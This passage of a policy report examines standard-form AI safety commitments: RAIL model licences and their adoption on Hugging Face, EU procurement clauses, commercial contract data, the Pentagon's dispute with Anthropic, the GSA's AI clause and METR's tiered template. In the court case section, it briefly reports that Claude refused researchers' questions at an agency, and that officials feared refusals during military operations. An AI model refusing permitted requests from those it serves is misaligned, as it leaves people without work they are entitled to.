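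Politics may explain part of this. All six signatories of the Accord are American companies that signed beside their own president, and the United States did not sign the Paris call, although its Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. Companies may care more about which government is asking than about how precise the text is. With only five texts and a few dozen companies, we can't separate the effect of politics from that of precision.

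Vagueness probably matters more while sponsors are deciding what to put in the text, before they ask anyone to sign. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found a similar pattern in US state legislation up to June 2026. The strictest proposals gained little support, while more modest ones that matched industry practice became law. If sponsors of voluntary codes also leave out whatever companies are likely to refuse, a long list of signatories partly shows that the sponsor asked companies for what they were already doing.

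Sponsors can also postpone the difficult wording. The companies behind the Accord have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those that signed the Paris call have promised a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, and a standardised format for publishing findings. These promises could eventually produce the precise shared text now missing. In 2024 the Seoul signatories similarly agreed to define their risk thresholds with governments and others before the French summit. By the end of 2025, nine of them had each written and published their own capability thresholds.

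## What happened when AI model licences got standard use restrictions?

A Responsible AI Licence, or RAIL, is a ready-made licence that lets people use an AI model but forbids certain uses, such as spreading deliberate falsehoods or predicting who will commit a crime. Anyone who shares the model, or a modified version of it, must pass the restrictions on to the next user. The restrictions bind only users, and the developer doesn't promise to test the model or report incidents. RAILs can therefore show how standard wording spreads, but not whether developers would accept such wording if it limited their own conduct.

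AI model licences offer much more data than the codes that companies sign. Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models, displays the licence label that each uploader chooses, so researchers can count tens of thousands of adoptions.

### A licence anyone could copy

One early RAIL came from BigScience, a research project that released the language model BLOOM in 2022. The licence's drafters say on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website that they then wrote a general version for any model, called OpenRAIL-M. Stability AI adapted the BLOOM licence for its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The "Open" in OpenRAIL means that people may modify, share and sell the model as long as they keep the restrictions attached. Other RAILs allow only research.

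*The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) describes the licence for a model that writes computer code. Anyone who shares the model must include the same or similar restrictions in their own legal agreement. For example, if a games company adapts the model and sells the result to film studios, its contracts with the studios must include such restrictions, so they apply to companies the original developer has never dealt with. BigCode also lets other developers copy or change the text of the licence, so they don't have to draft their own.

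### From 1% to 24%

RAILs spread quickly at first. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 174,163 model repositories on Hugging Face that had a licence in January 2024. RAILs accounted for 1% of licensed repositories in September 2022, 10% in January 2023 and 24% (41,700 repositories) in January 2024. Only the Apache licence, a standard open-source licence without use restrictions, was more common, at 38.1%. Open Future's *The Growth of responsible AI licensing* (2023) gives lower figures for the first few months, from 0.5% to 7%, but it covers only the OpenRAIL family.

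The most popular models were less likely to have a RAIL. When McDuff and colleagues ranked licences by downloads instead of by number of repositories, RAILs fell to fourth place.

They also interviewed four people who had released AI projects under these licences. One said that licensing was outside the team's expertise and would have required "resources that we didn't have". Another had decided against modifying an open-source licence because users would struggle to tell one version from another. These answers support the idea that standard wording saves work for both drafters and readers. But all four had chosen a licence with use restrictions, so the interviews don't show why other developers didn't.

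Developers soon had several such licences to choose from. McDuff and colleagues reduced 77 clauses from seven of them to 22 distinct restrictions. Almost all the licences dealt with discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Only some covered medical or military uses, and the Falcon model's licence had a noticeably shorter list of restrictions than the others.

### A menu of clauses

In March 2024 the researchers put a licence generator online. A developer specifies what it wants to license and whether others may use it commercially. The resulting licence contains ten mandatory restrictions, and the developer can choose from fifteen more. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reports that people created 308 licences in the first 14 months, not counting obvious tests. Some were for projects on salmon monitoring, self-driving cars and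 medical analysis.

About half of the users customised their list of restrictions. Each optional clause appears in 13% to 25% of the licences, so licences average fewer than three optional clauses each. The most popular clause forbids intentionally deceiving others, including by hiding a system's known dangers. The least popular forbids uses connected with a risk of death or injury, including inciting violence.

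Developers did not show strong demand for stricter terms, but some of the optional clauses add little to the mandatory ones. Every licence already forbids use "for weaponry or warfare", so a developer has little reason to add the clause on building military weapons. Every licence also restricts medical advice, which an optional clause restricts again. Optional clauses that overlapped less with the mandatory ones would better test how much developers want to add.

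The number of licences is also small compared with the tens of thousands of models that have a RAIL. Most developers that use a RAIL seem to adopt an existing text unchanged.

### Did the share fall?

In the 2025 study, 12.1% of models had RAILs and 61.5% had open-source licences. The RAIL share appears to have fallen sharply from 24%, provided both studies calculated their percentages the same way.

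The researchers looked at 1.7 million models in 2025, almost 650,000 of which had a licence. The percentages must be shares of the licensed models, because 61.5% of 1.7 million would be over a million, far more than had a licence. The 2024 study also used licensed models as its base, so the two are comparable in this respect. In 2025, 12.1% of licensed models, or about 79,000, had a RAIL. The number with a RAIL therefore nearly doubled in about 16 months, but the number with any licence almost quadrupled.

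The two studies may not have counted the same licences. The 2024 study counted 3,566 repositories under Meta's Llama 2 licence separately, although that licence also has behavioural-use clauses. The 2025 study states that it does not distinguish between RAILs and other licences with such clauses. Yet *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 19.0% of licensed models had a licence written for machine learning, a broader category than RAILs. The 12.1% may therefore leave out some licences that large companies wrote for themselves.

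| Date | Study | Licences counted | Licensed models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | McDuff and colleagues | RAILs | 174,163 | 24.0% |
| January 2024 | McDuff and colleagues | RAILs and Llama 2 | 174,163 | 26.0% |
| April 2025 | Jewitt and colleagues | All machine-learning licences | 605,367 | 19.0% |
| 2025 | McDuff and colleagues | RAILs, perhaps with similar licences | Almost 650,000 | 12.1% |

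The share fell on either definition. Even the broadest count for 2025 is below the 2024 figure for RAILs alone. The fall could be anywhere from about five to fourteen percentage points.

*License Distribution on Hugging Face*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, covers about 2.9 million models scanned in early 2026. OpenRAIL was still the most common licence family after Apache and MIT, which both allow almost any use. More than two-thirds of licensed models had a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source. RedMonk doesn't give a percentage for OpenRAIL, so it isn't clear from this scan whether its share has kept falling.

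Almost 70% of the models in the scan had no licence. The licence is blank unless the uploader chooses one, and leaving it blank has been far more common than choosing any standard text.

All these studies count labels, which can be wrong. RedMonk warns that some developers apply an Apache licence to models they trained using Llama, which they have no right to do. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that, of more than 4,000 models labelled with permissive licences such as Apache and MIT, 95.8% did not include the licence text. Many developers may have picked a licence from a list without reading it.

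### Why the licences spread, and why their share shrank

Much of the early growth in RAIL use probably came from a few developers' choice of licence. When a developer releases a popular model, other people adapt it and upload their own versions, usually under the same licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced 320,065 links between an original model and an adapted one, and found that the licence changed in only 15%. At that rate, a thousand adaptations of one RAIL model would add about 850 models under a RAIL, though only the original developer had compared licences and chosen that one. In January 2024, RAILs were most common among models that turn text into images, which McDuff and colleagues attribute to Stable Diffusion.

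Inheritance works just as well for other licences. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Alibaba's Qwen family made up 19.2% of them, mostly under the Apache licence. People who adapt Qwen will tend to keep that licence, so the share of RAILs could fall even if no developer changed its mind about use restrictions. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the fall this explains.

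When people did change the licence, they tended to choose one with fewer restrictions. Laufer and colleagues found that model licences shifted from those for Llama, Google's Gemma and Stable Diffusion towards ones such as Apache. Some of these changes may have broken the terms of the original licence.

Large developers could have used a RAIL but often wrote their own terms. Meta's Llama 2 licence, for instance, has extra requirements for products with more than 700 million monthly users, a commercial condition that no general template would contain. A company with its own lawyers also has less need for a ready-made text than a researcher without the resources to draft one. In Chae and colleagues' sample, 17.8% of models had a custom licence that included a use policy. This group combines RAILs with company licences such as Llama's and DeepSeek's. Another 3.4% were Gemma models, which have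 a separate policy, and 61.4% had permissive licences.

The companies' restrictions reuse the ideas behind the standard clauses in the RAILs, but the wording varies. BigScience's licence forbids using a model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Llama's policy also covers anyone who promotes or facilitates harassment. If a company runs a writing assistant and a customer uses it to compose abusive messages, Llama's wording seems more likely to cover the company as well as the customer, but a lawyer would have to read both texts closely to be sure.

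Permissive licences are simpler still. They mainly ask people to keep the licence text and copyright notices, and lawyers and software tools already recognise them, which is one of the network benefits of a common form. DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. The Allen Institute for AI removed the restrictions from its Dolma dataset, which let it release the language models it had trained on that data under the Apache licence. Stable Diffusion's developers also switched from a RAIL to an open-source licence, but later went back.

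Developers can also lose some legal and practical advantages by adding use restrictions. The Open Source Initiative doesn't approve licences that exclude particular fields of use, so a RAIL model can't carry its label. The EU's AI Act generally exempts providers of models with a free and open-source licence from having to give documentation to companies that build on those models, unless the model poses systemic risk. A developer that adds use restrictions may lose this exemption.

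### Can anyone enforce the restrictions?

Open-source licences have legal force largely because copyright protects software code. A user who ignores the conditions has no permission to copy the code, and the owner can sue. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably doesn't protect a model's weights, in part because no human wrote them. The developer would then have to rely on contract law and show that the user had agreed to the terms. That could be difficult if the user downloaded the model from a third party's page with no mention of the restrictions. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that the clauses have not been tested in court.

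Even a valid licence is hard to enforce. The blog post *Behavioural use licensing won't fix the negative impacts of AI* points out that the owner of an openly shared model has no effective way to monitor what people do with it, and that bad actors will ignore the licence. By the time the owner discovers a breach, most of the harm may already have happened. The post also questions an example clause against "untrustworthy information", since it is unclear who would decide what that means. The developer can update the licence to prohibit harmful uses discovered after release, but people who already have the model can continue under the old terms.

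The restrictions are also often missing from the licences of software that uses the models. Jewitt and colleagues (2025) traced popular models from Hugging Face into software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Only 0.4% of the software that used a model with a machine-learning licence had a licence of the same kind. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) puts the figure at 4.2%.

A programmer may license new code permissively as long as the software also includes the model's original terms, so these figures don't show that 96% or more of the programmers broke the rules. Jewitt and colleagues judged that 35.5% of links between models and software broke the model's licence, but they found only 3.2% when they applied the European Commission's compatibility rules, which cover conventional licences. Neither figure measures how often people used the models for forbidden purposes.

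Some supporters of RAILs make modest claims for them. In *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet*, Longpre, Biderman and colleagues (2024) say that licences restricting end use are better viewed as tools for establishing norms than as binding contracts. McDuff is a co-author. On this view, a RAIL has some value if it leads a well-meaning company to reconsider a risky use, even if nobody would ever sue. That effect is plausible, but none of these studies measured it.

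### Terms that don't fit together

A developer may want to combine material under two licences whose terms conflict. The GPL, a widely used open-source licence, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same terms and add no further restrictions, but an OpenRAIL licence requires such restrictions. McDuff and colleagues therefore warn that a developer whose project depends on GPL code may not be able to choose an OpenRAIL licence. A project that combines parts under two different RAILs will most likely have to satisfy the stricter set of restrictions.

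A developer's usage policy can conflict with its own licence. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but most Qwen models carry the Apache licence, which gives everyone broad permission to use them. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence doesn't allow for the policy's extra restrictions. They also found that the models' information pages didn't mention the policy, so a user could download Qwen without learning that the policy existed.

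### Standardised customisation

McDuff and colleagues proposed "standardized customization" in response to the growing number of variants. Developers would share a core of restrictions and choose any additions from a common list, so a medical project could add clauses without rewriting the whole licence. The generator follows this approach, giving each licence an identifier and recording the chosen clauses and the template version. Someone who has read one generated licence needs to read only the additions in the next.

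This would reduce the effort of reading licences and the accidental differences in their wording. It wouldn't resolve the conflict with the GPL, which doesn't allow any use restrictions. McDuff and colleagues accept that it also wouldn't show developers what users are doing. In their 2025 paper, they call for new tools to track whether people follow the licences, and suggest hidden marks in a model's output or public forums for reporting violations.

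The proposal also depends on developers choosing the same list, but they now have to choose among competing standards. Chae and colleagues have proposed a version of the Apache licence rewritten for models, with a use policy attached. *Current Model Licensing Practices Are Dragging Us into a Quagmire* (Duan, Du and colleagues, 2025) attributes many of the legal problems to the lack of a standard and offers its own set, the ModelGo licences.

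## Do customers ask for standard safety terms?

Standard model licences restrict what users may do with a model. A customer that pays for an AI system can ask the supplier for promises too, and public bodies, lawyers and a software company have written standard clauses for this. Customers seem to care most about their own data and about who pays if something goes wrong. The standard clauses contain little about the severe risks that frontier safety frameworks cover.

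### The EU's clauses for public buyers

A town buying software that helps decide who receives housing benefit needs the supplier to test the software, keep records and let staff overrule it, but the town's lawyers may never have written such a contract. In 2023, a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published model clauses for these purchases. It updated them in March 2025 to match the final AI Act.

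The full version is for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk because they could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The town's software would probably be one of them. A light version is available for other systems. According to Wall's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, only the full version requires the supplier to run a quality management system and to check before delivery that the product meets the requirements. The full version also has more detailed rules on audits.

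The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) requires the supplier, before delivery, to identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and to reduce them through the system's design where possible. The supplier must test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The data used to develop the system must be suitably representative of the people it will affect. The system must keep automatic logs, and the buyer's staff must be able to disregard its output or bring it to a safe stop. If the supplier later has reason to think the system no longer complies, it must correct the problem immediately and tell the buyer.

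The buyer can check all this through an audit once a year, and again after any substantial modification. The supplier has to open its premises and make its staff available for interviews. The buyer pays the auditor and normally a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs, but it owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds a breach. The buyer can publish the conclusions. A supplier that doesn't fix the defects by the deadline in the audit report is automatically in default. Someone who reads a frontier safety framework on a company's website has no comparable right of inspection.

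The buyer attaches the clauses as a schedule to its main agreement, which has to cover payment, delivery dates, governing law and most questions of liability. The clauses lack the official approval that the EU Code has. The Commission describes them as a working document that doesn't reflect its official position, and leaves the buyer fully responsible for using them.

Like METR's template, the text contains drafting errors that buyers could copy. It defines the buyer's data as "Public Organisation Data Sets", but uses "Publication Organisation Data Sets" in the provisions on who owns the data, how the supplier may use it and when the supplier must destroy it.

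### What the buyer still has to write

Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity an "empty shell". The article requires an appropriate level of each and leaves the details to annexes. The annex on accuracy contains only an instruction for the buyer to describe the levels it requires. The annex on robustness and cybersecurity names some kinds of attack, such as tampering with training data, but the buyer has to specify the measures against them.

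The town has to decide how often the software may wrongly reject someone who is entitled to housing benefit. Software that wrongly rejects one entitled applicant in a hundred is a very different product from software that wrongly rejects one in a thousand, probably at a different price. The town also has to decide how to measure the rate, which takes expertise it may not have.

Sanchez-Graells expects most public buyers to leave such annexes to the supplier or to point to an outside technical standard. Either way, the buyer accepts rules that somebody else has written. He thinks the few buyers skilled enough to fill in the annexes would have written similar clauses anyway. He proposes a library of developed options for each annex, so that buyers could choose among tested requirements.

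His criticism is right about the numbers, but he overstated it when he wrote that the 2023 version contained no substantive requirements at all. That version required that staff be able to stop the system, and it included a right to audit, which is valuable even with a blank annex. A more serious gap is that the 2025 text lets the supplier judge whether the risk remaining after its safeguards is acceptable, much as each signatory of the EU Code does.

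The Society for Computers & Law, an association for technology lawyers, has published AI clauses with one wording that favours the supplier and another that favours the customer. The customer's wording includes duties to build an off switch and to return to an earlier version if the system malfunctions. But many of its duties depend on "Good Industry Practice", which the parties must define. A supplier could therefore accept the customer's wording and, as Sanchez-Graells points out, undo much of it through the definition.

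It is hard to tell how many public bodies use the EU clauses. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* offers the files for download but gives no count of the contracts that use them. Wall writes, without giving figures, that the clauses are quickly becoming a source of good practice for private companies too, but thinks even the light version would be excessive for many products.

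Public buyers elsewhere have also produced templates. The GovAI Coalition, a network of mostly American local governments, offers a fact sheet for vendors to complete and a standard vendor agreement. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model AI clauses for government buyers. Templates alone don't show demand, but many governments publish their contracts, so researchers could search those for the standard wording.

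### What business customers negotiate

Many businesses have little chance to negotiate with the developer of a leading model. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the lawyers Steve Charkoudian and Omer Tene wrote for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that developers offered ready-made agreements to individuals and small businesses, and enterprise versions to larger ones. Only the largest customers with specific needs negotiated individual terms. Stronger protection usually cost more.

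Customers have more room to negotiate with the many smaller companies that sell software with AI features. Common Paper, which publishes free standard contracts and sells software for signing and managing them, offers an *AI Addendum* for these deals. It adds terms on data use, intellectual property, training rights, liability and ethical considerations to Common Paper's standard software contracts. The standard terms stay on Common Paper's website. The parties incorporate them by reference and sign a short cover page that lists their choices and any changes.

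This arrangement addresses one of the problems Goetz and Scott identified, because a reader who knows the standard terms can find every departure from them in one place. The parties also know which text they signed, because Common Paper leaves version 1.0 unchanged and posts any revision as a new version.

Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) has the best figures on what businesses do with a shared form. It draws on 16,140 signed agreements from 2,223 companies. Some are confidentiality agreements or contracts with early testers of a product, but the AI figures come only from Common Paper's Cloud Service Agreement, a standard contract for online software. Each year in the table ends in June.

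| Share of cloud agreements that | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI | 38% | 47% | 53% |
| Change the standard terms on AI | Under 4% | Not given | 20% |
| Forbid the vendor to train AI on customer data | Under 1% | 11% | 14% |
| Give the vendor training rights | About 3% | About 3% | About 3% |
| Allow unlimited liability for some claims | Not given | 1.1% | 10.2% |

The standard AI clause is a default that favours the vendor. It lets the vendor train its models on customers' data once the data has been combined and stripped of identifying details, and it includes a warning that AI output may be wrong. Companies can delete the clause if the product doesn't use AI. Customers that object to training have to ask for a change, and many more do so now than in 2024. If all the bans on training are in agreements that mention AI, about a quarter of those agreements contain one.

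Even so, most agreements that mention AI have no training ban. Some customers who signed these agreements may be content with the clause, and others may not have read it closely, but the two groups can't be told apart from the figures.

Vendors make some of the changes to protect themselves. Common Paper reports new wording that makes the customer solely responsible for the accuracy of AI output, on the grounds that the customer controls how the AI behaves. So some of the 20% of agreements with edited AI terms give the customer less protection than the standard form.

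Security terms have changed less. About a third of the agreements contain a security policy, and 91% of those policies require only "reasonable efforts". A growing share of agreements, 26% in 2026, link to a security policy outside the contract. Customers who accept such a link don't have to negotiate the text, but someone still has to read the policy to know what it requires.

These data come from a vendor and describe its own product. Companies that dislike standard contracts are unlikely to use Common Paper, so the sample probably overstates how willing businesses are to start from a shared form. The report doesn't include the number of cloud agreements in the sample, how many contracts use the AI Addendum, or how long the parties took to sign. So it shows which terms companies change, but not whether the form saved them time.

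### Which risks do these terms cover?

Customers outside Common Paper's sample ask for a wider range of promises. Charkoudian and Tene list common requests in AI addenda, which customers and vendors increasingly attach to their main contracts. Those about safety may require a vendor to commit to human oversight, keep logs, take steps against bias and report anything that affects the system's reliability, safety or security.

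The table sorts the terms by subject.

| Subject | EU high-risk clauses | Common Paper's cloud agreements | AI addenda described by IAPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Supplier uses the buyer's data only for the contract, unless they agree otherwise | Vendor may train on de-identified data unless the parties change this | Vendors often promise not to train on customer data without consent |
| Intellectual property | Supplier covers claims that the system infringes others' rights | Most agreements cover claims by third parties, often about infringement | Terms on rights in prompts and outputs |
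| Liability | Mostly left to the main contract | Caps, with more exceptions than before | Vendors often disclaim the accuracy of outputs |
| Safety in the customer's own use | Testing, human control, logs and audits | Warning that output may be wrong | Human control, logs and notice of problems |
| Weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control | No specific term | None reported | None described |

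A form from start-up finance has a similar emphasis. The National Venture Capital Association, an American industry group, publishes a model agreement for investors who buy shares in a young company. According to IAPP, in the October 2024 version the company confirms that its use of generative AI has followed the law and the tools' terms, that it hasn't entered confidential information into tools that learn from it, and that its use of AI hasn't put its ownership of important intellectual property at risk. An investor can learn from these statements whether the company owns its software, but not whether an AI model the company has built could help someone make a weapon.

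The standard texts cover safety, but mainly the safety of the system the customer is buying, when used as planned. The EU clauses go furthest, because they protect members of the public who aren't party to the contract, such as the people applying for housing benefit. But they don't protect someone harmed when a criminal uses the same underlying model elsewhere.

### Why customers may not pay to protect other people

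When a vendor promises not to train on a customer's data, the customer gets the whole benefit, but most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to people outside the contract.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that stronger testing would cost a developer $20 million a year and prevent expected harm of $100 million a year. The developer's 2,000 business customers would together bear $2 million of that harm. If the developer divided the cost equally among them, each would pay $10,000 for protection worth $1,000 to it. They would all refuse, although the testing would make society $80 million a year better off.

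The customers might not pay for the tests even if they would bear all the harm themselves. The protection would then be worth $50,000 to each customer, five times the customer's share of the cost. But the tests make the model safer for everyone who uses it, so each customer would prefer the others to pay. If only one customer demanded the tests, it could be charged $20 million. Developers have the same free-rider problem with the cost of writing a shared code.

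Customers do insist on protection against harm to people outside the contract when they could be sued for it, as intellectual property claims show. If an AI system copies a photographer's work, the photographer may be able to sue the business that published the result. The business therefore wants its vendor to cover the claim, and IAPP notes that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all offer paying customers some cover of this kind.

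A bank that uses a model to answer customers' questions has little legal reason to worry about an attacker who uses the same model to disable a hospital, because the hospital would have little basis for suing the bank. If the law made business customers share responsibility for such harm, or if insurers began asking those customers which models they used, the bank's lawyers would probably start asking about the developer's safety tests.

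Customers do have some interest in preventing severe accidents. A developer might have to withdraw its model after one, leaving the bank without the service, and some companies would avoid a developer they thought reckless. But the bank can partly protect itself by arranging a second supplier, and this would not protect the hospital.

### Certificates instead of clauses

A buyer can also ask for proof that an outside auditor has checked the supplier. Wall suggests a vendor could agree to keep its certification under ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management, in place of the EU clause on that subject. ISO/IEC 42001 is a similar standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems.

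Certificates could save a lot of reading. A vendor with 500 customers can undergo one audit and show them all the result, and a buyer without technical staff can check a certificate more easily than a 40-page safety document. But a certificate for a management standard mainly shows that an organisation has suitable procedures and follows them. The town could not learn from it how often its benefits software wrongly rejects people, nor could anyone learn how dangerous a frontier model has to be before its developer stops.

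Wall suggests how certificates might replace a clause, but that isn't evidence that buyers prefer them. Common Paper's report doesn't show whether they do either, because it tracks requirements for insurance but not for ISO certificates.

### When a customer rejects the restriction

The US defence department fought to remove restrictions that Anthropic wanted to keep for the sake of people outside the contract. It did so even though a government answers to the public and so might seem likely to pay for other people's safety.

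Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). According to the company's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

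The two sides didn't reach an agreement. In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which threatened its business with defence contractors as well as with the department. Anthropic challenged both designations.

Anthropic won the first case on 27 August, when a federal court in California struck down the designation under a law about the risk of an "adversary" compromising military systems. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also found the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

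The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. The law refers to the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a system, and the majority held that the department didn't have to prove hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the judges. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if Claude refused requests during an operation.

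According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority concluded that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. A developer that insists on a safety restriction may therefore now lose the customer's contractors as well as the customer.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought that it would probably agree. Contractors don't have to remove Anthropic's products unless a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

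A shared code might have strengthened Anthropic's position. If every capable developer had adopted the same two restrictions, the department could not have avoided them by changing supplier. But each developer would have had a strong reason to stay out of the code and take the contract. Unlike an ordinary customer, a government can also change the law or exclude a supplier, so the dispute is a poor guide to what banks or hospitals would accept.

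### The US government's standard clause

The phrase at the centre of the dispute also appeared, slightly altered, in a standard clause proposed for civilian agencies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the US government, published the first draft in March 2026. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and would have overridden the vendor's safety policies where they conflicted.

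GSA narrowed this licence after industry objected to the draft. In the June version, the government could use the model only for the purposes set out in the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA also withdrew a proposed ban on AI components from outside the United States.

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. It applies to new purchases of products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts. For now the clause is a deviation from GSA's usual regulations, a status that let the agency act before completing formal rulemaking. GSA has said it will hold another public consultation.

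Most of the final clause concerns data. Contractors must keep government data separate from other customers' data and may not use it to train models unless the contract expressly allows it. They must report within 72 hours any security incident that may affect the data. The government owns its data and anything the contractor develops specifically for it, while the contractor keeps its existing models and other intellectual property. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* also describes a duty to give the government commercially reasonable ways to oversee the model and intervene in its work.

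One GSA contract term could matter beyond the government's own use. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that a contractor has seven days to tell the government about a material change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. Under SB 53, large developers must publish material changes to their frameworks, but a developer could weaken a model's safeguards without changing its framework. The GSA clause might reveal such a change. However, the notice goes to the government, not the public, and the two uses of "material" leave room for argument about which changes count.

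The government can also run its own tests of a model, including safety tests, and suspend the model's use at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. Few private customers could demand such terms from a large developer.

The final clause still overrides a contractor's commercial agreements where they conflict with it, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains. So a developer that sells to the government can't use its standard terms of service to avoid the clause. But this can also work against safety, because the clause can override a developer's restrictions on use as well as terms that only protect its profits.

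Small contractors may struggle to pass the clause on to the companies that build the models. Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have had to vouch for its AI provider's compliance, although it had bought access to the model through an online agreement it couldn't negotiate. The final clause requires the contractor to use "best efforts" in checking subcontractors and to pass the relevant duties on to those that handle government data. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may be one of those subcontractors. The small company would then need the developer to accept the government's terms, and the developer could refuse.

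## Do tiers and above-floor versions raise commitments?

A small company that buys access to a model through an online agreement can't negotiate better safety terms, but it can choose between developers. That choice would be easier if some developers had publicly adopted a stricter version of a shared code. Supporters of graded codes hope such choices would push developers to promise more, while critics expect most developers to stop at the lowest level that earns a label.

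If a code sets its tiers by risk, a model that proves dangerous enough in testing moves into a stricter tier whether or not the developer likes it. This raises commitments, provided that the developer runs the tests honestly and can't change the threshold. If developers choose their own tier, a higher tier raises commitments only if they have a reason to want it. The EU's light and high-risk purchasing clauses fall between these two cases, because the system's risk determines which version fits but buyers don't have to use either.

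### Why a developer might choose the stricter version

A careful developer has trouble proving that it is careful, since its competitors also promise rigorous testing. Adopting a named stricter version of the code lets it make a claim that would be too expensive for a careless competitor to make truthfully.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stricter label brings a developer $10 million in extra sales. Meeting its terms would cost $2 million for a developer that already does most of the required testing and $15 million for a careless one. Only the careful developer adopts the label, so customers can tell the two apart. If the label brought in $20 million, both would adopt it. Customers could no longer tell them apart, but the careless developer would now be testing properly. If nobody checked, the careless developer could claim the label without spending the $15 million.

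Economists have a stronger version of this argument, known as unravelling. If five developers have safety ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and none reveals its rating, buyers assume the average, 3. The developer rated 5 gains by revealing its rating, which lowers the average of the other four to 2.5. The developer rated 4 then gains by revealing its own, and so on, until only the worst is silent and buyers can infer that its rating is 1.

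Unravelling requires buyers to care about the rating, realise that a silent seller chose not to reveal it, and trust what sellers do reveal. Revealing the rating must also be cheap. Rysman, Simcoe and Wang, in *Differentiation Strategies in the Adoption of Environmental Standards*, point out that unravelling may fail for environmental certificates because the underlying investments are hard to observe or verify. AI customers can't watch a developer's safety tests either, and most of them gain little from preventing harm to other people.

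### Why the floor might become the norm

A developer that writes its own framework may promise more than it has to because it doesn't know what regulators expect. Once an official floor exists, the company's lawyers can recommend promising only what the floor requires. Any extra promise could become a legal liability, and it earns nothing if customers only ask whether the company has signed.

A standard-form code could lower commitments only among developers that would otherwise have promised more than its floor. Developers that would have promised nothing could only raise theirs. The code's overall effect would therefore depend on how many developers of each kind there were.

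Critics also worry that labels reward companies for doing only the minimum for each level. If buyers see a company's level but not the details behind it, effort beyond that minimum has no marketing value. The same incentive can lead a company just below a cut-off to do more, because a little more effort earns it a better label.

### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR's pre-frontier template includes a risk-based tier. A developer starts under "Pre-Frontier Measures", which consist mainly of cheap benchmark tests. It stays there as long as its models score below one set of limits on general benchmarks, for example in mathematics and programming, and a second set on tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. It must also not have trained the models specially on chemical or biological data. If a model reaches the limit on even one benchmark, the "Frontier Measures"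 take effect immediately.

These are much more demanding. Before training a leading model further, the company must write a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the next stage will not produce dangerous capabilities for which it lacks safeguards. An outside organisation must approve the safety case. The company must repeat its full tests every six months, and whenever a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested. If it can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security matches the model's capabilities, it must halt frontier development. An outside body audits the company's compliance with the whole policy every year.

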